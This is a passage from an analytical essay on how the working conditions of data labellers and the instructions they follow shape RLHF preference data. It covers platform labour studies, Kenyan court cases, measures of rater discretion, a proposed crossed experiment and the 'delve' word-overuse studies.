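The argument becomes hard to test here, because a labeller's objection to a category and her acceptance of it as obvious can both be taken as evidence that the client imposed it. If she finds it obvious, she is assumed to have stopped noticing the imposition. But some labels are obvious without any pressure from the client, such as "bus" for a picture of a bus. Researchers could distinguish these labels from imposed ones by showing the same pictures to people who had never read the instructions, but Miceli and colleagues did not make this comparison. They do report that workers at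 both firms found the job easier with clear instructions and fewer categories, and they accept that the hierarchy gave people guidance as well as limits.

### From dependence to obedience

Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, extended this research to online platforms. They analysed 210 instruction documents and conducted 55 interviews, most of them with data workers at three platforms operating in Venezuela and a firm in Argentina. "Dispositif" is the philosopher Michel Foucault's word for an arrangement of texts, habits and tools that makes one way of seeing things look normal. The Argentine firm, which they call Alamo, appears to be the Buenos Aires firm from the earlier study, since the dates, the wage and several interviewees' code names match. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence about it.

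Their account starts with the labour market. Venezuelan inflation averaged about 3,000% in 2020, and the platforms paid in dollars. Workers there earned around $20 a week on average, while the researchers put the national minimum wage at about $1 a month. Olivia, who has diabetes and buys her own insulin, said that her platform was her only source of income. In Argentina, one of Alamo's project managers said that the firm preferred not to hire applicants who might find a job elsewhere. The firm meant to help those who most needed work, but the policy also gave it a workforce with few alternatives.

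The platforms could end that income at any time. Instructions warned that "low quality responses will be banned and not paid", and a response counted as accurate if it matched the client's. Workers could withdraw money only after earning a minimum of $5 to $12, so anyone banned before then lost the balance. Juan lost his account despite a high accuracy score, and never learned why. He did not ask on the platform's chat channel, because he believed asking could get a person banned.

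The software left workers little room to give a different answer. They chose from a fixed list of labels and could not alter it or suggest changes on any of the three platforms. Two of the platforms showed them a running accuracy score at the top of the screen. One also put recruits through an unpaid, week-long "boot camp". A worker named Cecilia said trainers there told them to "think like a machine and not like a human".

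A worker who thinks an instruction is wrong has good reason to follow it anyway. Gonzalo, who labelled hate speech, said the client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful and would mark him wrong if he did, although a Latino reads the sentence differently. Another client asked workers whether images were racist but told them not to count a type of antisemitic meme that the researchers considered a clear example of racism.

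A simple model shows how much a worker in this position risks by being candid. Suppose a rater prefers answer B but thinks that the vendor probably expects A. Let q be the probability, in her estimation, that it expects A. Let k be the chance that the vendor checks this item and removes her if she gets it wrong, and let V be what she would lose by removal, meaning her future earnings here minus what she could earn elsewhere. If she submits B, her expected loss is kqV. If she submits A, it is k(1 − q)V. Candour therefore costs her

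kV(2q − 1)

A Venezuelan worker who earned $20 a week, expected to keep working for a year and could otherwise earn only the minimum wage had a V of about $1,028. If k is one in a thousand and q is 0.8, answering one item candidly costs her about 62 cents, while some tasks paid only a few cents.

V depends on the gap between this job and the rater's next best one, so low pay alone is a poor measure of dependence. A laid-off editor earning $50 an hour with no other offers has much more to lose than a student earning $10 an hour who could get the same at a café. Anyone judging a dataset would learn more from raters' other job options, and from how easily the vendor removes people, than from an hourly rate.

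However, raters don't have to be poor to obey instructions. The UK raters to whom Röttger and colleagues gave detailed criteria for hate speech applied them closely because that was the task, although most of them can't have depended on labelling 200 posts for a living. Miceli and Posada interviewed no comparable group of secure workers, so they can't show how much more obedient dependence makes workers. They have stronger evidence on why mistakes in the instructions last. One client's labels for street scenes at first had no category for people lying on the ground. A worker who noticed could not add the category and had little reason to risk complaining.

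### Who designs the judgment

Labour-process theory, an older body of work, would predict much of this. It studies how employers turn the hours they have bought into the work they want. In its founding text, *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that modern management separates conception from execution. Managers plan a job and divide it into steps, and workers carry them out. Each step needs less skill, so it costs less, and workers no longer understand the whole job.

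Moritz Altenried applies this tradition to online platforms in *The Digital Factory* (2022). Braverman had criticised Taylorism, a system of standard tasks and close measurement. Altenried describes a digital version in which software splits up the work and monitors each worker. Miceli and colleagues saw the same separation in Sofia. Ali's team spent days outlining dents in photographs of cars, and he did not know what the client wanted the pictures for.

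Braverman's critics replied that managers cannot do without workers' own judgment. This objection is especially strong for preference annotation, because developers would not need raters if they could plan every judgment in advance. A developer can design the criteria, the screen and the checks, but the rater who reads the two answers still does part of the conception.

Other critics thought that Braverman overlooked how willingly workers cooperate. Michael Burawoy, who worked as a machine operator in a Chicago engine plant, described in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) how machinists made a game of beating their quotas and became absorbed in it. The scores and timers on data-work platforms may have a similar effect. A rater who chases a 98% accuracy score is matching the client's judgments, perhaps more because she enjoys the score than because she fears a ban.

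Psychologists have drawn too many of their experimental subjects from societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, or WEIRD. In *Discipline and Label*, Smart, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that most data workers live outside such societies but apply categories that come from inside them. They ask whether labels made under these conditions still hold in other settings.

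In one task from Miceli and Posada's documents, workers in Latin America had to sort faces into White, African American, Latinx or Hispanic, Asian, Indian and Ambiguous, a division that made little sense to many of them. In another, "foreign language" meant any language except English.

*Discipline and Label* is a work of theory and relies partly on the 2020 study by Miceli and colleagues for its claim that clients impose their categories, so it does not add a separate case. Most of its authors work at Google, which gives the criticism some weight as an admission. Raters should sometimes apply an outside standard. A rater in Manila who judges an answer for a tenant in Ohio ought to use Ohio's expectations about deposits. But she is then reporting what she believes Americans want, and the developer should not count her label as a Filipino preference.

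### Comparing answers under the same pressure

The task in these studies most like preference annotation for RLHF was on a platform that Miceli and Posada call Clickrating, where workers saw two lists of search suggestions and marked which was better. Clickrating was also the only one of the three platforms that let workers comment on what they were rating, which the researchers thought made the work more engaging. These workers therefore had somewhat more say than the people who outlined cars.

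Workers still faced pressure to match the client. One set of instructions for judging search queries began with a statement that the client valued workers' "individual opinion" and ended with the usual threat to ban those who gave low-quality responses. Workers therefore had to decide whether their own opinions might count as low quality.

Miceli and Posada report that platforms checked answers by repeating items, by using gold questions, and by comparing a worker's answers with those of other workers and treating the most common answer as correct. The last method rewards a worker for predicting her colleagues' answers. Venezuelan workers wrote guides for one another in Spanish, partly because the instructions were in English or badly translated, and partly to keep everyone's answers close to the majority's. One guide to a hate-speech task offered tips "to avoid being banned".

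Guides like these can distort preference data without anyone cheating. If 60% of raters, choosing independently, would pick answer A over answer B, two raters would agree 52% of the time, and a reward model would score A 0.41 higher than B. If half the raters instead followed a shared guide that recommends A, the share choosing A would rise to 80%, the agreement rate to 68%, and A's lead to 1.39. The vendor would take the higher agreement as a sign of better quality, but the developer would know less about what raters think. Even on questions of fact, the jury theorem would no longer apply, because it assumes independent votes.

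Guides do not necessarily circulate among the raters of a particular chatbot. It is also harder to write tips for comparing two long answers than for spotting slurs. A rater who cannot tell what the vendor expects has a q near one half, so she gains nothing by abandoning her own choice. Learning what the vendor expects would help her, which is why unclear metrics tend to send people to chat groups.

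In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in TIME that workers in Kenya had taken home between $1.32 and $2 an hour on a project for OpenAI through the vendor Sama. Sama disputed some of the figures and said that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax. The workers read passages describing sexual abuse, violence and hate, and labelled them so that OpenAI could train a filter to detect toxic text. The report is important evidence about pay and distress in the supply chain. Public debate often treats it as evidence about RLHF too, but the workers did not compare chatbot answers, so it doesn't show how raters chose between two replies.

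Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, acknowledge the same gap. They propose that strain could change raters' choices, for example by making exhausted people favour answers that offer immediate emotional comfort. In one of their illustrations, a fifth of the labels come from raters under strain, whose chance of picking the comforting answer is 15 points higher. The overall share then shifts by

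0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03

or three points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift, because everyone under strain leans the same way. The numbers are invented, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with little from preference ranking.

A more direct test of the labour argument would give the same contested pairs and instructions to two groups of raters, only one of which depends on the work. If dependence matters, that group should more often follow the rubric when it conflicts with their own taste, and more often guess the developer's view when the rubric gives no guidance. Neither of the Miceli studies included such a test. They give good reason to expect this pressure, but no estimate of how many comparisons it changes.

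### Kenya, the Philippines and the United States

For *Life After Meta* (2026), the wage-research organisation WageIndicator worked with the Data Labelers Association to survey 57 Kenyan workers across several kinds of data work. In the previous month, men had earned about 26,100 shillings (roughly $200) from their main platform or vendor, and women about 21,800 (roughly $170). After adjusting for hours, 94% of the women and 72% of the men earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs. Only two in ten men, and none of the women, earned enough to cover both living costs and expenses such as internet access and power, which self-employed workers pay themselves.

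Time was as large a problem as the pay rate. Some men reported 229 paid hours in a month, and women averaged 20 hours of unpaid work on top of their paid hours. Joan Kinyua, the association's president and a former data labeller, described sitting at a laptop for hours without knowing when a task would arrive, while still having to meet targets. Nine in ten respondents worried about their future.

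The survey probably overstates how anxious such workers usually are, because the respondents were volunteers and answered while a large vendor was dismissing staff. It also doesn't separate raters from people who tag photographs. WageIndicator interviewed Edwin Mwaura, who had both tagged photographs and written prompts for the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. After eight years, he found that ordinary employers did not value this experience. In the model above, his V had grown with every year he stayed.

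Vendors depend on their clients too. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would cut 1,108 jobs in Nairobi because Meta had ended a contract. According to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026), Sama said it had tried and failed to persuade the client to keep the work there. A vendor that may have to cut a thousand jobs when one contract ends has reason to deliver the labels its client expects, even if its raters disagree with them.

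In 2023, Washington Post reporters interviewed 36 freelancers in the Philippines who had worked for Remotasks, a platform owned by Scale AI. All but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for finished work. Their tasks ranged from labelling street scenes to editing text for language models. Scale replied that such problems were exceedingly rare. If a platform can withhold pay after the work is done, a rater has a reason to avoid answers that might be rejected, even when her account is not at risk.

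American contractors who rated answers from Google's Bard told Bloomberg in 2023 that they earned as little as $14 an hour, worked from complicated instructions and sometimes had three minutes to check an answer. With so little time, a rater is likely to reward what she can see at a glance, such as length and a confident tone. Her ratings may then reflect neither her own preferences nor the developer's.

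For a 2025 Guardian article, Varsha Bansal interviewed people who rated Google's AI products through the vendor GlobalLogic. When two raters scored a response differently, they met to reach a consensus. One rater said that in practice the more domineering of the two pushed the other into changing their answer. In such a case, the final label records only the more domineering rater's judgment. Google told the newspaper that these ratings help it measure its systems and do not directly affect its models, so they may not have been used as training data.

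These reports of pressure from timers, payment rules and colleagues come from people who agreed to speak to journalists. None shows how often raters chose answers they thought were worse. Raters with scarce qualifications, who can earn many times more than other raters, may have enough alternatives to ignore some of this pressure.

### Reasons for taking the work, and for organising

Many data workers value these jobs. Alamo's employees told Miceli and Posada that they were satisfied, and several from families who had worked in cleaning and construction were proud to have a desk job. Nati had lost her previous job and her mother was out of work when Alamo hired her. "Now I have a desk, a future, and I feel appreciated," she said. In Venezuela, Rodrigo left his job as an IT consultant because the platforms were the only way he could earn dollars. Mwaura complained about pay but also pointed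 out that the technology companies were providing Kenyans with work.

Vendors also say that these jobs can be much better than the local alternatives, and these accounts support that claim. But by the arithmetic above, people will take few risks with a job that is far better than their alternatives, so Nati's gratitude is compatible with her habit of guessing what the client would value.

Better working conditions might also help developers. All the engineers Miceli and Posada interviewed said that platforms were cheaper but that firms with stable teams delivered better data, because their staff gained experience and could talk to project managers. Employees with stable jobs are also in a better position to say that an instruction makes no sense, but at Alamo such remarks passed through several managers and rarely reached the client.

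Workers have organised on both continents. At Alamo, data workers made collective demands and won a fixed salary and benefits in place of contract work. In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association had 1,100 members by June 2026 and said it had met and trained about 30,000 workers in six months. Computer Weekly reports that 150 workers formed the African Content Moderators Union to seek better conditions for moderators and data labellers. WageIndicator reports that the vendor CloudFactory now offers contracts of three to six months on new projects.

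These gains in pay, contracts and hours could affect the labels too, because a rater with a six-month contract has less to fear from a single disputed item than one whose account can be closed overnight. Organised workers could also ask for rights more directly related to the data, such as the right to see why an answer failed a check or to appeal against the decision.

### Who employs a rater

To decide whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor, courts in many countries look at who controls how the work is done. The instructions, timers and accuracy scores that raters work under are therefore evidence of their legal status, as well as of whose judgment a label records.

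The most advanced lawsuits were brought by people who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi. According to Nothias, of New York University, Daniel Motaung sued Meta and Sama in May 2022 over pay, mental health support and union busting. More than 180 other moderators sued in March 2023, alleging unfair dismissal. Meta argued that it was not based in Kenya and did not employ them.

In an interim ruling in June 2023, Judge Byram Ongaya disagreed. The judge found that Meta was the moderators' "primary or principal" employer because it had set their work and performance standards, and that Sama was "merely the agent" (Mc Laughlin, 2023, *Kenyan employment court rules that Meta must provide psychological care*). Nothias adds that the moderators' use of Facebook's own software counted towards the finding. Newsday reports that both companies have defended their employment practices. The moderators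 earned about $414 a month, roughly twice what WageIndicator's respondents later reported.

The Court of Appeal allowed both cases to go to trial in September 2024. The labour court was due to rule on 12 February 2026 but postponed its decisions, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). In April it ruled in favour of 187 former moderators, according to Ground News' *Kenya* (2026). Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that in November the Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, was still calling for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing firms. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that another 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings from Meta and Sama. One of them accuses the companies of dismissing anyone who did not conform.

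Kenya's Court of Appeal also held in July 2026 that employers could not use the wording of a contract to deny workers their statutory rights, according to Kamau (2026) in *Court of Appeal Delivers Major Win for Casual Workers*. That case concerned casual workers employed by a county government, but raters with contractor agreements could make a similar argument. Parliament may move the other way. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya tech workers challenge bill that prioritizes foreign investment over worker rights* describes a petition by 35 workers against a bill before the National Assembly. The petitioners say the president promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits.

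California's rule is stricter on companies. Under the "ABC test", which the state's supreme court adopted in 2018 and the legislature later wrote into law, a worker counts as an employee unless the company can prove that she is free from its control in how she works, that her work falls outside its usual business, and that she has her own independent trade. A vendor that only sells labels would struggle to prove the second condition even if it gave raters complete freedom.

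Workers have brought such claims against vendors there. A suit filed in December 2024 accused Scale AI of underpaying people on its Outlier platform and wrongly treating them as contractors, and one filed in May 2025 accused Surge AI of the same misclassification. Both vendors supply data for training chatbots, so these suits are closer to preference annotation than the Kenyan cases, but the complaints give only the workers' side.

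Developers usually say that the vendor is the employer. Google told Bloomberg in 2023 that it did not employ the people who rated Bard and that its suppliers decided their pay, hours and tasks. Judge Ongaya's reasoning suggests that a developer may still count as an employer under such an arrangement if it sets the standards by which the vendor judges the work.

A company that tells a rater how to weigh truth against usefulness is telling her how to do the work, because the product is her judgment. A developer could reply that its instructions only describe the result it wants, as any customer's do. Someone who orders an oak kitchen doesn't become the carpenter's employer. But the carpenter still decides how to cut the wood, while the rater is told how to judge. If the company then argues in court that she was free to judge for herself, it will have to explain why it tested her with gold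 questions, whose correct answers were set in advance.

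## Measuring what raters add of their own

Unlike gold questions, most items in a dataset have no answer key, so raters have only the instructions and their own judgment. The more often the instructions don't settle a choice, the harder it is to argue that raters merely pass on what the developer thinks. Researchers call the freedom this leaves raters "discretion", and some have tried to measure it.

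### When principles agree, conflict or are silent

The idea comes from legal philosophy, where a judge has discretion when the law does not decide the case. A rule such as a speed limit either applies or does not, but principles such as free speech and public safety can both bear on the same case, and the judge then has to decide which weighs more. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues treat raters as judges of this kind. They check separately whether each principle on a list favours answer A, answer B or neither.

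The principles agree on a pair of answers if at least one favours one answer and none favours the other. In that case, the rater has no discretion. The principles conflict if at least one favours each answer, and the rater has to decide which principle matters more. For the headache answers, for example, "be helpful" might favour the blunt one and "refer to experts" the cautious one. If none of the principles favours either answer, the rater has no guidance from them.

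Buyl and colleagues applied this scheme to two public datasets, the harmlessness part of hh-rlhf, which contains comparisons by Anthropic's raters from 2022, and PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University. As principles they used 21 statements from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that drew up rules for a chatbot with public input. The statements include being as helpful as possible, never endorsing conspiracy theories and protecting free speech. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which answer each principle favoured.

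The principles conflicted on 15 to 20% of pairs. In one hh-rlhf conversation, a user with no work experience wanted to invent some for a résumé to get a job as a lawyer. One answer offered to help fix the résumé. The other asked whether the résumé was bad because the user had not done the things listed on it. GPT-4o judged that the principle of being helpful favoured the first answer and the principle of serving the common good favoured the second. The rater picked the second, but a rater who picked the first could also have cited a principle from the list.

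Relative to these 21 principles, raters had discretion over at least 15 to 20% of pairs, because that figure excludes pairs where none of the principles favored either response. This is the best numerical evidence against the view that raters only transmit a standard, since even 21 principles leave a sizeable share of choices open.

When principles conflicted, the hh-rlhf raters sided most often with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They sided least often with being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. They didn't side with any principle every time. This ranking may not reflect the raters' own values, because this part of the dataset was about avoiding harm and the ranking fits that assignment.

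Another reason for caution is that the values preference labels appear to reflect depend partly on the question the researchers asked. PKU-SafeRLHF has separate labels for which answer is more helpful, which is safer and which is better overall. The ranking of principles behind the overall labels orders about a quarter of all pairs of principles differently from the ranking behind the helpfulness labels, and about a third differently from the ranking behind the safety labels.

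### Departures from principles that agreed

Raters also sometimes chose one answer when the principles agreed that the other was better. They did so on 28.9% of such pairs in hh-rlhf. In PKU-SafeRLHF, they did so on 14.4% for overall preference, 20.0% for helpfulness and 14.0% for safety. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and compare the whole process to a kangaroo court.

The 28.9% measures how far the raters' choices were from an outside standard, as GPT-4o interpreted it. It doesn't show that the raters disobeyed instructions, because nobody had given them the 21 principles. Anthropic published its hh-rlhf work in 2022, two years before the paper on Collective Constitutional AI appeared.

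That distance could have several causes, one being that GPT-4o may have misjudged what a principle favoured. When two other models were asked only which hh-rlhf answer was better, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against GPT-4o's consensus on 9.3% of the pairs where it chose an answer, and DeepSeek-V3 did so on 15.6%. GPT-4o itself did so on fewer than 1%, as expected, since it was being compared with its own judgments. Some of the raters' departures probably reflect only a second reader's disagreement with GPT-4o.

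Raters' careless mistakes are unlikely to explain most of their departures from the principles. Buyl and colleagues trained two reward models on the hh-rlhf comparisons, and the models' predictions contradicted the principles on about 22% and 23% of the pairs where the principles agreed with one another. Random mistakes should largely cancel out when a model learns from many thousands of choices, so these high rates suggest that many raters departed from the principles in the same direction, because they shared a taste or a different standard. This evidence is indirect, since the reward models correctly predicted only about 75% of raters' choices.

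Tighter rules plausibly lowered the rate in PKU-SafeRLHF by leaving raters less room for departures. Anthropic let its raters decide for themselves what counted as harmless. The Peking University researchers defined 19 categories of harm, and raters had to rank an answer free of all of them as safer than an answer that fell under any. But the two datasets also contain different conversations, so the comparison cannot show how much the rules contributed.

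Buyl and colleagues doubt that a developer could remove discretion by writing more principles, because a new principle that settles some pairs the existing ones leave undecided will usually create conflicts on others. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) makes a more general argument, drawing on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation. It argues that even a clearly worded principle leaves open which features of a case matter, how broadly to read its terms and how much it should weigh against other principles. For example, someone told to "avoid harm" still has to decide whether needless worry about a headache is a harm, and a further principle about worry would need interpreting too.

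This argument shows that somebody must interpret the principles, but that person need not be the rater. Razeghi points out that the extra judgment can also enter through the instructions, the tie-breaking rules or the way a developer combines labels. OpenAI used its InstructGPT instructions to tell raters whether helpfulness or harmlessness came first. A rater with those instructions would have had a company ruling on which of the two conflicting principles should take priority in the résumé request.

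So the 15 to 20% describes how much room 21 general principles leave for raters' own judgment. A developer's actual instructions may leave much less. To measure how much, researchers would have to sort the pairs by those instructions, including the rulings on hard cases, and usually only the developer and its vendors have all of these.

### InstructGPT's unscreened raters

OpenAI's researchers also collected judgments from unscreened raters, who came from the same vendors as the original group. These raters liked InstructGPT's outputs about as much as the original group did, which is some evidence that the model had not merely learned the quirks of 40 people.

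Ouyang and colleagues report that pairs of unscreened raters also agreed more often than pairs of screened raters (77.3 ± 1.3% of the time versus 72.6 ± 1.5%). If the screened raters had agreed with each other mainly because they were selected for agreeing with the researchers, the unscreened raters should have agreed less.

A second experiment used only the original raters. The researchers divided them into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, rotating until each group had been left out. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in their training data and 69.6% of those made by the raters left out. Random guessing would get 50%, so the models kept about seven eighths of their advantage over chance (19.6 of 22.4 points) when predicting the choices of new raters.

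The ceiling for such predictions is well below 100% because two raters agree only 73% of the time. Even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would match an individual rater on between 73% and 84% of pairs, depending on how evenly the disagreement is spread, so 69.6% is respectable. The labels evidently reflect something these raters had in common, and only a little that a reward model could learn about particular people.

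But a good average can include raters whom the model predicts badly. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examined algorithms that try to predict each person's opinions of a text. The algorithms did better for people who agreed more with others, but having more labels from a person made no significant difference. A reward model could therefore predict most unseen raters well and fail on the few with unusual views. The paper also suggests that dataset creators who want more predictable labels should work on their guidelines to raise agreement, so good predictions for unseen raters may result from the instructions raters were given.

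Neither experiment shows where the common element in raters' judgments comes from. Raters may agree because they like similar answers or because they have read the same document. All the raters in the five-way split had the same screening test, instructions and chat room. A reward model would have predicted the judgments of new members of this team well whether it had learned only OpenAI's rules or only a widely shared taste.

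OpenAI reversed the order of priorities in its instructions between training and the final evaluation, so it matters which version the unscreened raters received. When Ouyang and colleagues introduce these raters, they name the vendors and mention that the raters took no screening test, but they don't mention the instructions. The raters presumably worked from the evaluation version, since they evaluated finished models.

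If the 72.6% for screened raters comes from training comparisons, the two groups differed in their instructions as well as in how they were selected. They may also have compared different material. Comparisons of finished models may well have included a weak model such as GPT-3, while most training comparisons were between outputs of similar models. Clearer instructions or easier pairs could explain the five-point gap, in which case it would be little evidence of what screening does.

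### Instructions and taste in one equation

A little algebra shows why more data of the same kind would not help. For a pair of answers, let G be +1 if the instructions favour A, −1 if they favour B and 0 if they are silent. Let T be the strength of the rater's own taste for A, which is negative if she likes B better. Suppose that the log-odds of her marking A, meaning the natural logarithm of the odds, are

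αG + βT

This formula replaces the earlier rule for when a rater marks the cautious answer with the probability that she marks it. The weight of the instructions is α, and the weight of her own taste is β. If raters only pass on the developer's judgments, β is zero, and if the data literally record "human preferences", α is zero.

Suppose the instructions favour A and 77% of raters mark it, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.2. Raters who only follow the instructions (α = 1.2, β = 0) would produce this result, but so would raters whose choices don't depend on the instructions at all (α = 0, β = 1, T = 1.2). Ten times as many labels would make the estimate of 1.2 more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

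Adding other pairs does not solve the problem. For any number c, and any β other than zero,

αG + βT = (α − c)G + β(T + cG/β)

The right-hand side describes raters who give the instructions less weight but whose own tastes lean further towards what the instructions recommend. They make every choice with the same probability as the raters on the left, so in statistical terms the data do not identify α and β.

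An auditor with a copy of the instructions could work out G for each pair and measure how strongly raters' choices follow it. This would isolate α only if raters' own tastes were unrelated to the instructions. They seldom are, since both usually count against garbled, rude or false answers. The auditor would therefore attribute to the instructions many choices that raters would have made without them.

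Two other ways of reading a dataset have the same problem. One is to infer the principles behind raters' choices. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) notes that "principles are underdetermined by preference annotations", because a single choice can rest on several unrelated or even conflicting reasons. A rater may have picked the cautious headache answer for its accuracy, its kindness or its length.

Another approach is to classify the values that appear in the text. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) did this by hand for 6,501 items from hh-rlhf. Seeking information was the main value in 37% of them, knowledge in 31%, and justice and rights in 3%. These figures are useful for knowing what text a model will be trained on. But they depend heavily on what people asked the chatbot about, and they cover rejected answers as well as chosen ones, so they cannot show whether a value came from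 a rater, an instruction or the subject of the conversation.

### A crossed test

To separate the two weights, researchers have to vary the instructions and the raters independently. The smallest experiment that does this has two pools of raters and two sets of instructions, with half of each pool randomly assigned to each set.

In this invented example, the pools are nurses and engineers who have never done preference annotation. They compare the blunt and cautious answers about the headache, and the table shows the share who choose the cautious one.

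| Pool | Instructions put caution first | Instructions put directness first |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 86% | 35% |
| Engineers | 69% | 17% |

The two rows differ, so the raters did more than transmit instructions. The two columns also differ, so the raters weren't only expressing their own tastes. To measure these differences, we can convert the figures to log-odds, which gives 1.82 and −0.62 for the nurses and 0.80 and −1.59 for the engineers.

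G is +1 in the first column and −1 in the second, so half the distance between the columns gives α, which is about 1.2 for both pools (1.22 for the nurses and 1.19 for the engineers). The average of each row gives the contribution of taste, βT, which is 0.60 for the nurses and −0.39 for the engineers. Changing the instructions moves the log-odds by 2.4, and changing the pool moves them by 1.0. In this example the instructions matter more, but the raters do more than transmit them, because their own taste also has a substantial effect.

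The calculation assumes that the two sets of instructions shift raters' judgments equally in opposite directions. If the cautious set had a stronger effect, both row averages would be too high by the same amount, but the difference between the pools would still be 1.0. A third condition, in which raters get no instructions and say only which answer they would rather receive, would make this assumption unnecessary.

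Suppose that 73% of the nurses and 35% of the engineers then choose the cautious answer. The gap between the pools is 1.6 in log-odds, compared with 1.0 under instructions, so taste keeps about 60% of its usual influence when raters follow the instructions. This ratio estimates β if T is measured by what people choose for themselves. It is perhaps the most useful number, because it measures how far a particular set of instructions suppresses raters' own preferences.

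Someone running such a test would have to watch several things:

- Raters should be new to the work, since an experienced rater's taste may already reflect an earlier employer's instructions.
- Each person should see only one set of instructions, because nobody can unread the first set before starting on the second.
- Pay, hours and checks should be the same for everyone. If only one pool worked under strain, the shift that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose would look like a difference in taste.
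- The pairs should include contested ones. On a pair where one answer is gibberish, all the cells would show nearly 100%.

The result would also apply only to the pools and instructions tested. Instructions would look unimportant if the two rulebooks were almost identical, and raters' own taste would look unimportant if both pools were made up of nurses.

The experiment would need a modest number of judgments. With 400 raters in each of the four cells, each judging the pair once, the standard error of each estimate of α would be about 0.09. Fewer raters could each judge many similar pairs instead.

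Published work covers parts of this design. Röttger's hate speech experiment gave one pool three sets of instructions, which corresponds to a single row of the table. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) is closer to a single column. It collected comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and told all of them to follow their individual opinion "rather than an external rubric". The paper describes using a rubric as more common. Differences between countries in that dataset are good evidence about taste, but they don't show how much taste would still affect the comparisons if people followed a rubric.

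In 2022, OpenAI had two groups of raters and two sets of instructions, with different orders of priority, for the same kind of work. If it had given both sets of instructions to both groups on the same pairs, it would have had the full design and could have estimated the effect of the instructions separately from the effect of the raters.

### Favourite words

Without a crossed test, researchers can still study choices that the instructions probably don't cover. If they don't, G is zero and whatever remains comes from the rater, or at least from the task. Vocabulary is a good candidate because few developers would write a rule favouring a word such as "delve".

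ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" became a public joke in 2024. Willison (2024) noted that articles on the medical research site PubMed used the word 10 to 100 times more often than a few years earlier. In an article that AOL republished, the journalist Alex Hern suggested that the chatbot had picked up the English of the people who trained it. "Delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States, and AI companies outsource work to Africa.

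The theory has weaknesses. InstructGPT's raters lived mostly outside Africa, and the Kenyan workers on OpenAI's project with Sama did not compare answers. Hern also wrote of workers who supplied example inputs and outputs. People who write example answers put their own vocabulary directly into the training data. A rater who compares two answers writes neither, so her English can affect the model only if she tends to prefer answers that resemble it.

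Researchers have tested whether people prefer such answers. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) identified 21 words that had become more frequent in scientific abstracts, probably because of chatbots. It found no evidence that the models' architecture, algorithms or training data caused the overuse. Tests on Meta's Llama models were consistent with RLHF contributing to it. An online experiment with human judges was less conclusive, because participants seemed to react to "delve" differently from the other words. Some may have already associated it with ChatGPT.

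A follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), imitated the feedback task more closely and found that people did favour text with the overused words. Zina Ward, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that participants showed "a very slight preference" for abstracts with words such as "showcase" and "underscore".

Even a very slight preference can have a large effect after training. Suppose 52% of raters choose the version of an answer that contains "underscore" over an otherwise identical version without it. The reward model then scores it 0.08 higher. If the penalty for straying from the original model has a weight of 0.05 and training reaches the optimum, the odds of writing the first version rather than the second grow by a factor of

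e^(0.08/0.05) = e^1.6 ≈ 5

The numbers are invented, and real training stops short of the optimum. Still, the example shows how training could turn a leaning that no rater would notice in herself into a chatbot habit apparent to millions of readers.

These experiments support the claim that judgments nobody asked for can pass from raters to models, but not Hern's more specific claim about African English. *Word Overuse and Alignment* leaves open whether the preference comes from who the evaluators are or from something about the task. A person judging an abstract quickly might take "underscore" as a sign of education wherever she lives. Instructions that reward a professional tone could have the same effect, in which case G would not be quite zero. To separate these explanations, researchers would need several pools of raters who speak different varieties of English, all comparing the same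 texts under the same instructions.

### Raters who contradict themselves

The equation assumes that a rater has a taste, T, for each pair. Ghafouri and colleagues dispute this, citing sixty years of research on people who answer survey questions without a settled opinion. Their objection differs from the labour critique. Their evidence comes from PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets in which people gave their own ratings and had no company policy to apply.

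One PRISM participant rated the same exchange three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100. In the exchange, a user typed "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. A PluriHarms participant gave the maximum harm rating of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Across three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of participants' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

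The researchers also examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant had given the same exchange two scores at least 15 points apart. They judged that the participant had no real attitude in 25 cases, formed an opinion on the spot in 14, was confused about the task in four and held a genuine but unsettled view in one. These judgments rest on the researchers' own sense of where a preference is plausible. The researchers also selected the cases for inconsistency, so the figures don't show how often participants lack a real attitude.

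Their most striking result is that removing the less consistent raters from PluriHarms flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by about 13 points out of 100. More consistent raters tended to be stricter, so the inconsistency doesn't simply average out. The researchers add that the inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks, so carelessness doesn't fully explain it.

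In the detailed analysis, the 13 points (13.19 before rounding) are the difference between the mean ratings of the more consistent half and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent half raises the overall mean by only half as much, or about 6.6 points.

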